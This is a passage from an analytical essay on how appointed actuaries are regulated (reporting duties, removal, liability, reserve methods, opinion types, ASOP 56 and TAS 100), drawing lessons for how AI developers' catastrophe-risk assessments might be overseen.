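Section 342 allows the Treasury to impose such a duty, and it did so in regulations made in 2003. An appointed actuary must inform the regulator on reasonably believing any of the following:

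- The insurer has broken, or may have broken, a regulatory requirement, in a way that may matter significantly to the regulator's decision whether to act.
- The information may matter significantly to whether the insurer still meets the minimum conditions for holding its licence.
- There is a significant risk that the assets backing long-term policies are, or may become, insufficient.
- There is a significant risk that the insurer is failing, or may fail, to take reasonable account of the interests of its long-term policyholders.

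The threshold is low, since the actuary doesn't need to be sure that the insurer has broken a rule. The last item also covers more than solvency. In judging it, the actuary may consider how the insurer sets bonuses, how it treats different classes of policyholder and what it has told its customers.

The liability insurer in the example sells no long-term policies, so only the first two items apply to it. If it has £750,000 in cash against claims of £900,000, it can't cover what it owes, and the actuary has to report because the insurer's licence is in question. The duty still applies after the change of title, because the FCA's *SUP 4.5 Provisions applicable to all actuaries* covers actuaries who fill the role the PRA now requires. A Chief Actuary is also a senior manager under British rules, with a general duty to tell regulators what they would reasonably expect to know.

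If an actuary fails in a duty to give the FCA information, the FCA may disqualify them from acting for any authorised firm or publish a statement about the failure, under the provision reproduced by Better Regulation. This threat helps an honest actuary, who can truthfully tell the board that they might lose their career if they stay silent.

Canada also imposes a duty to report, but in stages. The actuary must first report in writing to the chief executive and the chief financial officer any matter that is materially harming the company's financial condition and needs correcting. The directors receive a copy. An actuary who then thinks the company is not taking suitable action must send the report to the Superintendent and tell the directors. A British insurer's actuary can go straight to the regulator. Section 342 requires a bank's management to be told of a compulsory report at the same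 time as the regulator, unless there are compelling reasons against it, but this requirement does not cover insurers.

The Canadian sequence gives managers a chance to fix an honest mistake, and most problems with a reserve develop slowly enough to allow this. The sequence would suit an AI developer less well, because if the assessor raised a concern about a model due for release within days, the company could release it before it had finished considering the concern.

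The American instructions impose a much narrower duty, which arises when the actuary finds that the filed opinion relied on data or other information that was factually wrong at the balance sheet date, and that the correct facts would have materially changed the opinion or stopped the actuary from issuing it. The actuary must then notify the board or its audit committee in writing within five business days. If the effect is unclear and the insurer doesn't supply corrected data and support within ten business days, the actuary must also notify the commissioner. The insurer must forward any amended opinion to the commissioner within five business days and send the actuary proof that it has done so. If the proof doesn't arrive, the actuary must contact the commissioner.

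This procedure sets precise deadlines and leaves managers little room to stall, but it excludes errors in assumptions and claims that turn out worse than projected. An American actuary who realises in June that last year's assumption about court awards was badly wrong has no duty under these rules to tell anyone before the next opinion.

The British and Canadian reporting duties also have a gap, because they depend on what the actuary believes. An actuary who suspects trouble can avoid the duty by not looking closely enough to form a belief. Managers may also share less with someone who is obliged to report them. The duty therefore needs support from the rights of access and the yearly report, which make the actuary examine the figures.

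### Removal and resignation

None of these countries guarantees the actuary's job. What their laws mostly do is stop an insurer from removing an actuary quietly.

The American procedure is the most elaborate. An insurer that replaces its actuary must notify the commissioner within five business days. It then has ten business days to send a letter stating whether it and the former actuary disagreed, in the previous 24 months, about the content of the opinion. The subjects include the type of opinion, its wording, the quality of the data and the risk of material adverse deviation (the risk that claims will exceed the reserve by more than an amount the actuary has declared material). Within the same ten days, the insurer must ask the former actuary to state in writing whether the letter is accurate. The former actuary has ten business days to answer, and the insurer must forward the answer to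 the commissioner.

The reply is due at most five weeks after the replacement. State analysts use NAIC's *Statement of Actuarial Opinion Worksheet* (2026) to check, among other things, whether the actuary has changed since the last opinion and whether the notice and the letter arrived on time.

An insurer that dismisses its actuary must report any disagreements from the previous 24 months, even those resolved to the actuary's satisfaction. Otherwise, a company could pressure its actuary into agreeing and then truthfully report that no dispute remained. The 24 months normally cover two annual opinions, so an insurer can't hide a disagreement by waiting a year before the dismissal.

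The NAIC's draft guidance narrows the requirement somewhat. Regulators want to be told about material differences between the actuary's final estimates and the insurer's reserve, but they do not expect notice of routine discussions, such as comments on a draft that lead the actuary to change it. This exception is sensible because every valuation involves some argument. However, an insurer could persuade its actuary to lower the estimates over several drafts and call the process routine. The former actuary can contradict this in the reply, but a consultant who hopes to work for other insurers has a reason to keep the reply mild.

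In Britain, section 344 puts the duty on the actuary, who must notify the regulator without delay after being removed, resigning early or not being reappointed. The actuary must also report any connected matter that the regulator ought to know about, or state that there is none. An actuary who resigns in disgust or accepts a generous settlement must therefore either disclose the problem or make a false statement in writing.

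The British version seems better designed on this point because the message doesn't pass through the insurer and resignation is explicitly covered, whereas the American rule refers to an actuary "replaced by an action of the Board". But the American procedure gives the regulator both sides of a dispute and requires each side to respond to the other.

Canadian directors who remove the actuary must inform the Superintendent in writing. The departing actuary must also give the directors and the Superintendent a written statement of the reasons, and a successor must ask for that statement before accepting the post. This requirement makes it harder for directors to get a more agreeable opinion by replacing the actuary, because the next candidate learns of their predecessor's objections.

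### Personal liability

An actuary who reports a problem may fear a lawsuit as much as dismissal. The company might sue for breach of confidence, or a manager might sue for defamation. Section 342 deals with claims for breach of confidence. Canada's Act deals with defamation by giving qualified privilege to statements and reports that actuaries and auditors make under it. This defence fails if the speaker acted with malice.

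The American instructions contain the most broadly worded protection from liability, but it covers only the procedure for correcting an opinion that relied on wrong facts, not the opinion itself. Under that procedure, no appointed actuary is liable "in any manner to any person" for a statement made in a good-faith effort to comply.

These protections cover only the act of reporting, so an actuary who sets a reserve negligently may still face a claim from the insurer. This limit is reasonable, because an actuary with complete immunity could sign a careless estimate without being liable for it. A court can judge a reserve estimate by comparing the work with established methods. It would be much harder for a court to decide what a careful estimate of AI catastrophe risk looks like, and the person who signed one would have little idea what care the law expected.

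An actuary who is protected from lawsuits can still lose income. British employment law lets workers claim compensation if an employer dismisses them for making a protected disclosure to a regulator, but only after they have lost the job. A consulting firm may have no claim if a client declines to renew its contract.

### Who pays the actuary

The actuary marks the American actuarial opinion E for an employee of the insurer or C for a consultant, and regulators accept both. An employee may depend on one insurer for their whole salary. A consultant is not employed by the insurer but may still depend on a few large clients, and therefore on the industry.

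Ireland also tried to regulate the managers who might put pressure on an appointed actuary. Mandatory professional guidance from the Society of Actuaries in Ireland (1995) applied to appointed actuaries and to other actuaries who were directors or senior employees of life insurers. A chief executive who was an actuary therefore answered to the same profession as the appointed actuary he was pressuring. This helps only where managers belong to the profession, and few people who run AI developers would belong to a profession of risk assessors.

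The state could avoid the conflict by doing the calculation itself, as Massachusetts did from 1858. It would then need enough actuaries to value every insurer, and they would know each business less well than someone who worked there. An appointed actuary is cheaper and has better access to the company, but the regulator must rely on someone whose income comes from that company and whose incentives the law can only partly improve.

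## How an actuarial opinion is reached and worded

Before signing a statement of actuarial opinion, an American appointed actuary uses the insurer's records to estimate its unpaid claims and compares the estimate with the reserve management chose.

### From past claims to an estimate

Actuaries often start with a claims triangle. Suppose a liability insurer has made the payments below, in millions of dollars, by the end of 2025. Each row covers one year's accidents, and the amounts are running totals.

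| Year of accident | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | 56 | 70 | 77 |
| 2023 | 32 | 64 | 80 | |
| 2024 | 38 | 80 | | |
| 2025 | 40 | | | |

The chain-ladder method fills in the empty cells by assuming that newer claims will grow as older ones did. Payments for 2022 to 2024 doubled from $100m after one year to $200m after two. Payments for 2022 and 2023 then grew from $120m to $150m in the third year, a factor of 1.25. In the fourth year, payments for 2022 grew from $70m to $77m, a factor of 1.1. For simplicity, the example assumes that the insurer pays every claim within four years.

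Multiplying the $40m paid so far for 2025 by 2, 1.25 and 1.1 gives a final cost of $110m, so $70m is still to pay. Only the last two factors apply to the 2024 claims, which also come to $110m, with $30m still to pay. The 2023 claims should reach $88m, leaving $8m to pay. The chain-ladder estimate of unpaid claims is the sum of the three unpaid amounts, $108m.

Most of that depends on one number, the $40m paid in 2025. Every extra $1m paid in the first year adds $1.75m to the estimate of what remains. Suppose the insurer hired more claims handlers and paid $4m in 2025 that it would normally have paid in 2026. The claims are no more expensive, but the chain-ladder method treats the faster payment as growth and overestimates the unpaid amount by $11m.

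The Bornhuetter–Ferguson method is less sensitive to this. It starts from what the insurer expected claims to cost when it set its premiums, say $88m for 2023 and $99m for each of the next two years. It uses the triangle only to estimate the share still to be paid. If claims grow to 2.75 times their first-year total, the insurer has paid about 36% after one year and has 64% left to pay, or $63m of the $99m expected for 2025. The same calculation gives $27m for 2024 and $8m for 2023, for a total of $98m.

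The two methods' estimates differ by $10m on the same records, and neither method is always better. If courts have started awarding more to injured people, the expectation behind the $98m is out of date, and the higher payments in 2025 are an early sign. The actuary has to find out why payments rose, partly by asking the people who handle the claims. *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques* (Friedland, 2010), a textbook for Casualty Actuarial Society students, covers many such methods because no single one works in every situation.

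### From estimates to a range

The actuary can also vary the assumptions within each method. First-year payments grew by a factor of 1.87 for 2022, 2.0 for 2023 and 2.1 for 2024. If the latest factor is the best guide, the chain-ladder estimate rises to $114m. If the actuary thinks stricter selection of customers has cut the expected cost of the 2024 and 2025 claims by 8%, the other method gives $91m. Allowing for another 1% of growth after the fourth year would add almost $4m to the chain-ladder figure.

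After discarding estimates that are hard to defend, the actuary might settle on a reasonable range of $90m to $115m. The claims could still cost more than $115m, because the range covers reasonable estimates, not every possible outcome. Statistical methods can describe the wider spread of outcomes. *Loss Reserving*, a chapter in an open textbook, covers Mack's model, which attaches a margin of error to the chain-ladder estimate, and bootstrapping, the resampling technique that candidates learn for Exam 7. Both use data from the triangle, so they can't show the cost of a kind of court ruling that has never affected that data.

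Much of the range comes from judgement, and an actuary under pressure could use that judgement to please the managers. The confidential actuarial report behind the opinion makes this harder. The NAIC's draft guidance for 2026 says that the phrase "actuarial judgment" is not enough to support an assumption and that actuaries need to give a reason. The report must also show how the estimates changed from the previous year's and discuss what caused any material change. If an actuary switches to a more flattering method and the change is significant, the actuary must also disclose it in the public opinion.

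### The four parts of the opinion

The opinion is much shorter than the report. The NAIC requires it to have four labelled parts and suggests wording for two of them, the scope and opinion paragraphs. Regulators encourage actuaries to use their own words where those would be clearer.

The identification paragraph covers who the actuary is, their qualifications, their relationship to the company, and when the board appointed them.

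In the scope paragraph, the actuary lists the reserves under review and gives the date up to which they considered new information. If a court decides an important case in February and the actuary stopped taking in information in January, readers can tell from this date that the opinion doesn't reflect the decision. The actuary also confirms that they checked that the company's data was reasonable and consistent.

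In the opinion paragraph, the actuary normally states that the reserves meet the insurance laws of the insurer's home state, follow accepted actuarial standards, and "make a reasonable provision" for all unpaid claims and the cost of settling them. If someone outside the actuary's direction analysed a material part of the reserves, the actuary must name that person in the same paragraph. From 2026, the actuary must also state in the confidential report what share of the reserves that person analysed and whether the actuary reviewed the work.

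Regulators consider the relevant comments, the last part of the opinion, the most valuable. There the actuary describes the risks that could make this particular company's reserve wrong. General remarks about the economy, judges or politics don't count. "Court awards may rise" would be too vague, but the actuary could usefully write that half of the unpaid claims come from roofing firms in one state, where an appeal court is about to reconsider the time limit for suing. The actuary also comments on reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy from other insurers, because a reserve that assumes a reinsurer will pay is too low if the reinsurer can't.

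AI developers could adopt the rule against general remarks without using any actuarial mathematics. A developer can truthfully write in a risk report that advanced models may behave unexpectedly, but so could all its competitors. A regulator would learn more from reading that the developer had never tested its model with the tools customers can now connect to it.

### The five types of opinion

The actuary must choose one of five types of opinion, and the first three depend only on how the company's reserve compares with the range of estimates that the actuary considers reasonable. Under the Actuarial Standards Board's *Statements of Actuarial Opinion Regarding Property/Casualty Loss, Loss Adjustment Expense* (2024), a professional standard known as ASOP 36, a reserve within that range is reasonable. If the reserve is below the minimum, the opinion is "deficient or inadequate", and the actuary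 must disclose the minimum. If it is above the maximum, the opinion is "redundant or excessive", and the actuary must disclose the maximum. Excessive reserves are a problem because they let managers hide profit in a good year and release it in a bad one.

The other two types apply when the actuary can't judge some or all of the reserve. In a qualified opinion, the actuary identifies an item that nobody can reasonably estimate, explains why, and gives an opinion on the rest. The actuary doesn't have to qualify the opinion if the item is unlikely to be material. If the data or analysis is too poor to support any conclusion, the actuary may issue a statement of no opinion and must give the reasons.

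Insurers faced this kind of problem in 2020, when they had no record of pandemic claims like those COVID-19 might produce. In slides on writing opinions at the time, the consultancy Willis Towers Watson mentioned that an actuary could use a wider range for these claims or treat them as "not estimable".

An AI risk assessor would need the same two options, and would probably use the second more often. The assessor might be able to estimate how often criminals will use a model for fraud but have no basis for a figure on loss of control. A qualified opinion would let them sign the fraud estimate without appearing to endorse a figure for loss of control. But an actuary usually qualifies an opinion over one part of the reserve, whereas the part an AI assessor leaves out could be most of the risk. A regulator would have to decide beforehand whether a developer may release a model when the opinion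 excludes the most serious danger.

### A reasonable reserve that could still be too low

Suppose the insurer's managers record a reserve of $93m in the accounts, and the insurer's surplus, the amount by which its assets exceed what it owes, is $40m. The actuary can call the reserve reasonable because it lies within the actuary's range of $90m to $115m. But if the claims cost $115m, which the actuary considers a defensible estimate, the insurer would lose $22m, more than half its surplus.

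The actuary must therefore also address the risk of material adverse deviation. To do this, the actuary chooses a materiality standard, which is the size of shortfall that would matter to the people who use the opinion. The actuary states it in dollars and explains the choice. The Actuarial Standards Board suggests bases such as a percentage of surplus, a percentage of reserves, or the loss that would trigger regulatory action. Here the actuary chooses $8m, which is 20% of surplus.

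The actuary then adds the standard to the carried reserve, which gives $101m. Under ASOP 36, if that total falls within the range of reasonable estimates, the actuary should find that a significant risk exists. Since $101m is well below $115m, the actuary has to answer yes. In 2010, the NAIC required a comment only when the actuary found a significant risk. Actuaries must now comment either way, so readers no longer have to guess whether a missing comment meant the actuary had looked and found nothing.

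With the same range and the same $8m standard, other carried reserves would give these results:

| Carried reserve | Type of opinion | Reserve plus standard | Must the actuary find a significant risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $85m | Deficient; actuary discloses the $90m minimum | $93m | Yes |
| $93m | Reasonable | $101m | Yes |
| $108m | Reasonable | $116m | No, but may do so |
| $120m | Excessive; actuary discloses the $115m maximum | $128m | No, but may do so |

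The $85m reserve is $5m below the lowest figure the actuary can defend. The managers may still prefer it, because carrying $85m instead of $93m raises the reported surplus from $40m to $48m, before tax, with no change in the company's assets. They can avoid a deficient opinion by adding $5m to the reserve or by persuading the actuary to lower the bottom of the range to $85m. The second option keeps the reported surplus at $48m, but it leaves evidence in the actuarial report.

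The test for significant risk partly makes up for this weakness. A wider range makes it easier for managers to defend their own figure, but it is also more likely to include a serious shortfall. If the actuary widened the range to $85m to $125m, a reserve of $108m would still be reasonable, but the actuary would now have to report a significant risk.

This test could be more useful for AI than the verdict that a reserve is reasonable. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance that its model causes a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, and the assessor considers anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable. With a range that wide, calling the developer's figure reasonable means very little. But if the regulator has set a limit of 1 in 1,000, part of the assessor's range is above it, so the assessor would have to report a significant risk even though the developer's estimate was reasonable.

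The actuary publishes the materiality standard before anyone knows what the claims will cost, so a company that turns out $12m short can't argue that $12m was unimportant. However, the actuary chooses the standard after seeing the range and the carried reserve. In the $93m case, a standard of $23m would bring the total to $116m and remove the obligation to find a significant risk. Readers would see that the actuary considered a loss of more than half the surplus immaterial, which should discourage such a choice. State analysts also apply a numerical warning test, the Bright Line Indicator, and the NAIC instructs them in its worksheet to follow up if the insurer triggers it and the actuary has found no significant risk. For an AI model, setting the threshold before the tests begin would be safer, because nobody would yet know which threshold the model would pass.

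### What the public sees

The opinion is public, but the range usually isn't. The public learns one end of the range only when the reserve falls outside it. In this case, anyone can read that the actuary considers the $93m reserve reasonable, uses a materiality standard of $8m and sees a significant risk that the reserve will fall short by more than that. A reader who knows ASOP 36 might guess that the range extends to at least $101m, but couldn't tell that it ends at $115m.

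Regulators get the figures in a separate, confidential document, the Actuarial Opinion Summary. Under the instructions reprinted in the American Academy of Actuaries' *Property/Casualty Loss Reserve Law Manual* (2025), the actuary gives the range and any single best estimate, the carried reserve, and the difference between them, both before and after reinsurance. Where the home state requires the summary, it is normally due by 15 March, two weeks after the accounts. Another state can ask for a copy if it shows that it can keep the document confidential.

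State regulators created the summary because the publicly filed opinion contained too little information and they wanted to spot troubled companies before the full report was available. Insurers filed the opinion on 1 March but didn't have to make the report available until 1 May. The idea came from a Texas proposal in May 2002, according to the history of the NAIC's *Property and Casualty Actuarial Opinion Model Law* (2003). The drafters had to decide whether actuaries should disclose their estimates at all, whether states could keep the estimates secret if the federal government asked for them, and whether the profession's disciplinary board should see them. Not every state has enacted the law.

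In the $93m case, the summary would quickly attract analysts' attention. They use the NAIC's worksheet to compare the carried reserve with the actuary's best estimate or the midpoint of the range. The midpoint is $102.5m, so the reserve is $9.5m below it, a gap that is almost 24% of surplus and exceeds the actuary's materiality standard. An analyst could then request the full report.

The Washington State Legislature's *Statement of actuarial opinion* makes the opinion public and the summary, report and work papers confidential. A provision passed by the Washington State Legislature (2006) lets the insurance commissioner hire another actuary at the insurer's expense if the commissioner finds the report unacceptable. Under the same law, unless the actuary committed fraud or wilful misconduct, only the insurer and the commissioner can sue the appointed actuary for damages over the opinion,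 so a policyholder with an unpaid claim can't sue the actuary for carelessness in writing it.

The usual reason for confidentiality is that the estimates are commercially sensitive. Secrecy may also make actuaries more candid, since a published worst case could frighten customers away from an insurer that would have survived. AI developers have another reason for confidentiality, because a detailed account of how a model could help build a weapon might be dangerous. It would suit them to publish the conclusion and give the regulator a confidential file. But this protects the public only if the regulator employs people who can understand the file, as state insurance departments do with their own actuaries.

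### Errors and later claims

An opinion can turn out wrong because the actuary used false information or because the future differed from the forecast. The NAIC treats only the use of false information as an error that the actuary must report to the board, under the deadlines described earlier. This duty lasts until the end of the year in which the actuary issued the opinion. A parallel rule covers the confidential summary.

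Suppose the insurer discovers in June that its records left out $4m of payments made in 2025 on that year's accidents. Correcting the first-year total to $44m raises the chain-ladder estimate of unpaid claims from $108m to $115m. If the correction also raises the bottom of the actuary's range above the carried reserve of $93m, the reserve was deficient all along, and the actuary must correct the opinion. If instead a court ruling in June made the same claims $7m more expensive, the original opinion would stand, because the ruling came after the date of the accounts.

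This definition leaves out some mistakes that a regulator would want to know about, such as a formula applied wrongly to correct data. The NAIC's guidance partly addresses this by advising companies to contact the regulator about problems that don't meet the definition, and it recommends an amended opinion in some of these cases. An amended opinion should carry a clear label, the date of the amendment and an explanation, so that nobody mistakes it for the original.

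Forecasting errors show up in later years' accounts. The chain-ladder estimate of $108m implies that the insurer will pay $68m in 2026 on accidents up to 2025 ($40m for 2025, $20m for 2024 and $8m for 2023). If it pays $80m, the actuary has to work out whether claims are larger than expected or the company is settling them faster. One year's payments may not be enough to tell. In this example the insurer will have paid everything by the end of 2028, and anyone can then compare the total with the $93m in the accounts.

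When a company repeatedly underestimates the cost of claims, the actuary must name in the summary the reserves or management decisions mainly responsible. This rule applies if the estimated cost of earlier years' claims rose by more than 5% of the previous year's surplus in at least three of the last five years. For an insurer with $40m of surplus, that means an increase of more than $2m. A similar rule applies to the public opinion when claims from earlier years have grown unusually fast compared with surplus. Regulators don't accept "reserve strengthening" as the reason, since this only means that the company raised its reserve.

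An AI risk assessor could set up a similar check for events that happen often enough to count. Before a release, the assessor might forecast that users will get past a safeguard ten times in the first six months. If they do it sixty times, the assessor would have to explain the error before signing the next opinion. The check would work much less well for catastrophes. If the true chance of one is 1 in 1,000 a year, a decade without one is about 99% likely, so an assessor who had put the chance at 1 in 100,000 would probably still look accurate after ten years.

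## Professional standards for actuarial models

When nobody can check an actuary's estimate against events for decades, others can only judge how the actuary produced it. American actuaries have a standard for modeling, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56* (ASOP 56). Since October 2020, it has applied whenever an actuary builds, chooses, uses or reviews a model and someone relies on the output in a way that matters to them. Under the Board's definition, a model doesn't have to use numbers, so a written analysis that rates an AI system's danger as "high" or "low" could count.

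### From hurricanes to every kind of model

In the late 1990s, American insurers were using simulations of earthquakes and hurricanes to set property premiums. Specialists from other fields had built these models, and the actuaries who used them couldn't check the science. In June 2000 the Actuarial Standards Board approved ASOP 38, *Using Models Outside the Actuary's Area of Expertise*, which covered only property and casualty work. AI risk assessors would start in much the same position, because they would depend on computer scientists and security researchers for most of what they knew about a system.

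Models then spread through the rest of actuarial work, and their results began to appear in company accounts. In 2010 the Board asked its life insurance committee to start work on a new standard. A discussion draft, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Modeling in Life Insurance and Annuities* (2012), drew 19 letters. The Board then decided that the standard should cover every practice area. It published four more drafts between 2013 and 2018, received 139 letters about them and adopted ASOP 56 in December 2019. A separate group worked on making ASOP 38 a standard on catastrophe models for all actuaries. The Board had approved that revision by the end of 2019 but still had to check it against ASOP 56.

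In the last round, the Board deleted a clause from ASOP 56 on margins, the amounts that actuaries add to an estimate for caution. It thought the clause didn't give enough clear guidance, since some purposes require a margin and others rule one out. As a result, ASOP 56 doesn't specify how cautious an actuary should be, which is one of the first things a regulator of AI developers would want to settle.

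### A model of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Suppose a frontier developer is about to release an AI system that is good at finding software flaws. The developer asks an actuary how much extra damage criminals will do with the system in the first year.

The actuary assumes that criminals make 2,000 serious attempts a year to break into large companies. Without the system, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $4m, for a total of $400m. The actuary expects attackers to use the system in half of their attempts and succeed in 10% of those. Successful attacks rise from 100 to 150, so the system adds $200m of damage.

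The actuary also allows for a 1% chance that attackers use the system to break into software that thousands of companies share, at a cost of $50 billion. This adds $500 million to the average loss, more than the ordinary attacks do, and brings the total to $700 million.

### Requirements the actuary could meet

Under ASOP 56, the actuary should understand the model's intended purpose and confirm that the model can serve it. There is a 99% chance that the system adds about $200m and a 1% chance that it adds more than $50 billion. The $700m average describes almost no actual year, so it would be a poor answer for a regulator worried about disasters. An actuary who knows the purpose can report the two parts separately.

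The actuary should also understand how the model works, which assumptions affect the result most, and where the model is weak. This is easy for someone who built the model, who would know, for example, that the extra damage from ordinary attacks doubles to $400m if attackers who use the system succeed 15% of the time instead of 10%.

The Actuarial Standards Board suggests testing a model by tracing its inputs back to their sources, checking formulas, varying the main assumptions to see whether the output moves as expected, and explaining any change since the previous run. An actuary could run all of these tests on the cyberattack model. They would find a misplaced decimal point, but they wouldn't show whether 10% is the right success rate.

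ASOP 56 also requires the actuary to consider whether assumptions are reasonable in combination, and to disclose any materially unreasonable output that results from combining them. Suppose the developer argues that attackers will use the system in only a quarter of attempts, that they will succeed 7.5% of the time and that each success will cost $3m. Each change might be defensible on its own, but together they cut the extra damage from ordinary attacks from $200m to less than $38m.

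The actuary should also evaluate model risk and take reasonable steps to reduce it. Model risk is the risk of harm from relying on a model that represents its subject badly or that people misuse or misread. One useful control would stop the developer's staff from changing the success rate without leaving a record. However, the actuary may weigh the cost of such steps against the reduction in risk. An insurer that skimps on them bears much of the resulting loss, whereas an AI developer would save the money and leave most of the risk with the public. A standard for AI would therefore need to specify whose losses to include when weighing cost against risk.

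### Requirements the actuary could meet only by disclosure

When choosing assumptions, the actuary should consider actual experience of the risk, if it is relevant and reliable enough. If it isn't, the actuary can use related experience, such as industry-wide records, as well as forecasts and other sources. For data, ASOP 56 refers the actuary to ASOP 23, the standard on data quality.

Insurers' claims records could support the $4m figure for the cost of an ordinary attack. But the 10% success rate is for a system that nobody outside the developer has used. Records of attacks with earlier systems would help only if the new one had similar abilities. The actuary would have to rely on the developer's tests and on expert opinion, and disclose how limited this evidence is.

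An AI developer might give a risk assessor its own simulation of how attackers would use the system. Actuaries may use another party's model even if they can't get enough information about it or can't understand its inner workings, but they must disclose how much they relied on it. They must also make a reasonable attempt to learn the model's intended purpose, how it generally works, what it is sensitive to, and its main strengths and limitations. This rule lets actuaries use hurricane models without expertise in meteorology, and it would let an AI risk assessor use a simulation whose details the developer kept secret. Readers would know that the assessor had relied on the simulation, but they couldn't tell from that disclosure whether it was any good.

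The actuary would need to rely on experts for the 1% chance of a shared-software disaster. In deciding how far to rely on them, the actuary may consider whether they are experts in the right field, whether other experts have reviewed the model, and whether those experts disagree in ways that matter. The actuary may also consider whether the underlying science "is likely to produce useful models" for the purpose. For hurricanes, an actuary can point to a long record of storms and well-understood physics. For AI, one security expert might put the chance of disaster at 0.1% and another at 5%. The disaster would add $50 million to the average loss under the first estimate and $2.5 billion under the second. Under ASOP 56, the actuary could still choose 1%, but the report must disclose the reliance on experts and the material weaknesses of the estimate.

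### Where validation fails

The actuary should also validate the output by checking that it reasonably represents what is being modelled. One suggested method is to set the inputs to the conditions of an earlier period and compare the output with what happened. The actuary could remove the AI system from the calculation and see whether the model reproduces the losses from a year when attackers did not yet have such help. A close match would support the $400m baseline, but the comparison would not test the $200m or $500m figures, which answer the developer's question.

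Testing the model on held-back data has the same problem, since no part of the record includes attacks made with an unreleased system. The actuary could also compare the result with another model's, but if both models took their success rates from the same few experts, their results would agree even if the experts were wrong.

A strict actuary would conclude that nobody can validate the model for this purpose before release. They would either decline to give the $700m figure or disclose a material deviation from ASOP 56, using the procedure in ASOP 41, the standard on actuarial communications. A more relaxed actuary could reach a different conclusion from the same text, because the list of validation methods is optional and the historical comparison applies only "where applicable". They could vary a few assumptions, find that the output changes sensibly, and report $700m as the output of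 a validated model.

Two earlier drafts of the standard, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Proposed Actuarial Standard of Practice* (2013) and *Modeling* (2016), had a disclosure headed "Failure to Meet Intended Purpose". The final standard has no disclosure with that title. The actuary can still report such a failure as a known weakness or a deviation, but a hurried reader could more easily miss it there.

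### The British standard

British actuaries follow the Financial Reporting Council's Technical Actuarial Standard 100, or *TAS 100* (2023). Its seven principles cover risk identification, judgement, data, assumptions, models, documentation and communications. The word "must" marks a mandatory requirement and "should" a regulatory expectation. An actuary who departs materially from an expectation has to show how the work still complies with the principles.

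| Subject | ASOP 56 | TAS 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness for purpose | Actuary confirms, using professional judgement, that the model reasonably meets its purpose | Actuary must ensure that the model is fit for purpose |
| Other methods | Comparing the output with another model's is optional | Actuary must consider credible alternatives when making material judgements |
| Extreme events | Actuary considers whether the model can show volatility | Actuary should consider whether the model pays enough attention to extremes |
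| Documentation | Actuary should consider preparing it | Actuary must document enough for a competent reviewer to assess the judgements |
| Statement of compliance | None required by ASOP 56 itself | Actuary must include one in material work and provide evidence if the user asks |

The British rules would be stricter for the cyberattack actuary. An actuary who couldn't show that the model was fit to estimate the average loss might have to claim only that it shows, for example, which assumptions matter most. The Financial Reporting Council's *Technical Actuarial Guidance* (2024) lists several responses to a serious limitation, including restricting the model's use and "abandoning the model".

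TAS 100 also deals more directly with pressure from a client. Actuaries must look for bias in their assumptions, and the Financial Reporting Council expects them to check for adjustments made "to reflect a desired outcome". If the client sets an assumption that the actuary considers inappropriate, the report should indicate any material effect on the results. Suppose the developer insists that its system will raise attackers' success rate by one percentage point instead of five. The estimated extra damage from ordinary attacks falls from $200m to $40m, and the report should make clear that the developer's assumption caused the difference. An American actuary can use the client's figure and disclaim responsibility for it under ASOP 41.

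British standards also require actuaries to identify the circumstances in which a judgement should be reviewed, if it underlies a decision that will last for some time. This requirement would suit AI particularly well. An AI risk assessor could specify that an estimate lapses if the developer gives the system new tools or if attackers obtain a copy without safeguards. The developer would then find it harder to keep citing an old assessment of a system it had since changed.

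TAS 100 automatically binds only members of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA). In a response to a consultation on the standard, the IFoA complained that people who want to be certain their work is outside its scope can resign their membership. A legislature that wanted similar rules for AI risk assessors would have to apply them to everyone who does that work.

### Judgement and disclosure

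The main criticism of these standards is that an actuary can comply with them and still produce a badly wrong estimate. ASOP 56 lets actuaries use professional judgement to decide whether the standard applies, whether a model suits its purpose, how much to document and whether a departure from the standard is material. *Defined benefit pension valuations* (2021), a briefing on the standard for pension schemes, explains that actuaries may decide whether they need to apply it in full.

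The Actuarial Standards Board warns in its background notes that even a prudent, carefully used model leaves uncertainty, and that actual results may differ significantly from the model's output. If a model put the chance of a shared-software disaster at 1% and the true chance were 10%, an actuary who had disclosed every weakness in the model would have complied with ASOP 56 but understated the expected loss from such a disaster tenfold.

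A standard probably couldn't require the right answer instead, because nobody knows it before release. Afterwards, a single disaster wouldn't prove that an estimate of 1% was too low, since events with a 1% chance sometimes happen. A regulator could prescribe the assumptions, as Massachusetts once did for life insurers, and this would stop developers from choosing flattering ones. But if the regulator got the success rate wrong, every developer's estimate would contain the same mistake.

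Defenders of the standards can reply that disclosure lets another expert find the error. If the report gives the 10% success rate and attributes it to three of the developer's employees, a reviewer doesn't need to trust the first actuary's judgement. The reviewer can ask outside specialists for their own estimate, then put it into the model and recalculate the loss within minutes.

This is a good reply when a qualified reviewer sees the work, but ASOP 56 makes review by another professional optional and doesn't require the actuary to disclose confidential information. An AI regulator would therefore need the power to demand the full report, as state insurance departments can.

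Disclosure also helps reviewers find doubtful numbers more than missing threats. The cyberattack model covers only attacks by criminals. If the AI system could break into other computers without being told to, a reviewer could check every assumption in the report, find none wrong, and still miss the danger. When assessing the risk of an AI catastrophe, it would make sense to have a second team list the threats before reading the first team's report.

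### When actuaries use AI themselves

Actuaries have begun to face some of these problems in their own work, because they increasingly use AI systems that they can't fully explain. *The use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in UK actuarial work* (Davies, Kinshuck and Paterson, 2023), produced for the Financial Reporting Council, reports on a survey of 104 people and 20 interviews, all conducted in the first half of 2023. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extensively), respondents rated their use of AI and machine learning at 2.1 on average. The average was 1.1 in pensions and 2.5 in general insurance, where actuaries mainly used the techniques for pricing. The survey targeted actuaries who already used AI, so use across the profession was probably lower.

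Most participants in a study by Davies and colleagues said their organisations had kept their formal governance processes and adapted them informally, mainly to make results easier to explain. Some organisations required more senior approval or fuller documentation for AI. But participants disagreed about what counted as AI, and some included generalised linear models, a statistical technique that actuaries have used for years. Where AI had its own approval process, labelling a model as AI could affect how closely anyone checked it. The researchers also heard that few actuaries had the skills to review AI work.

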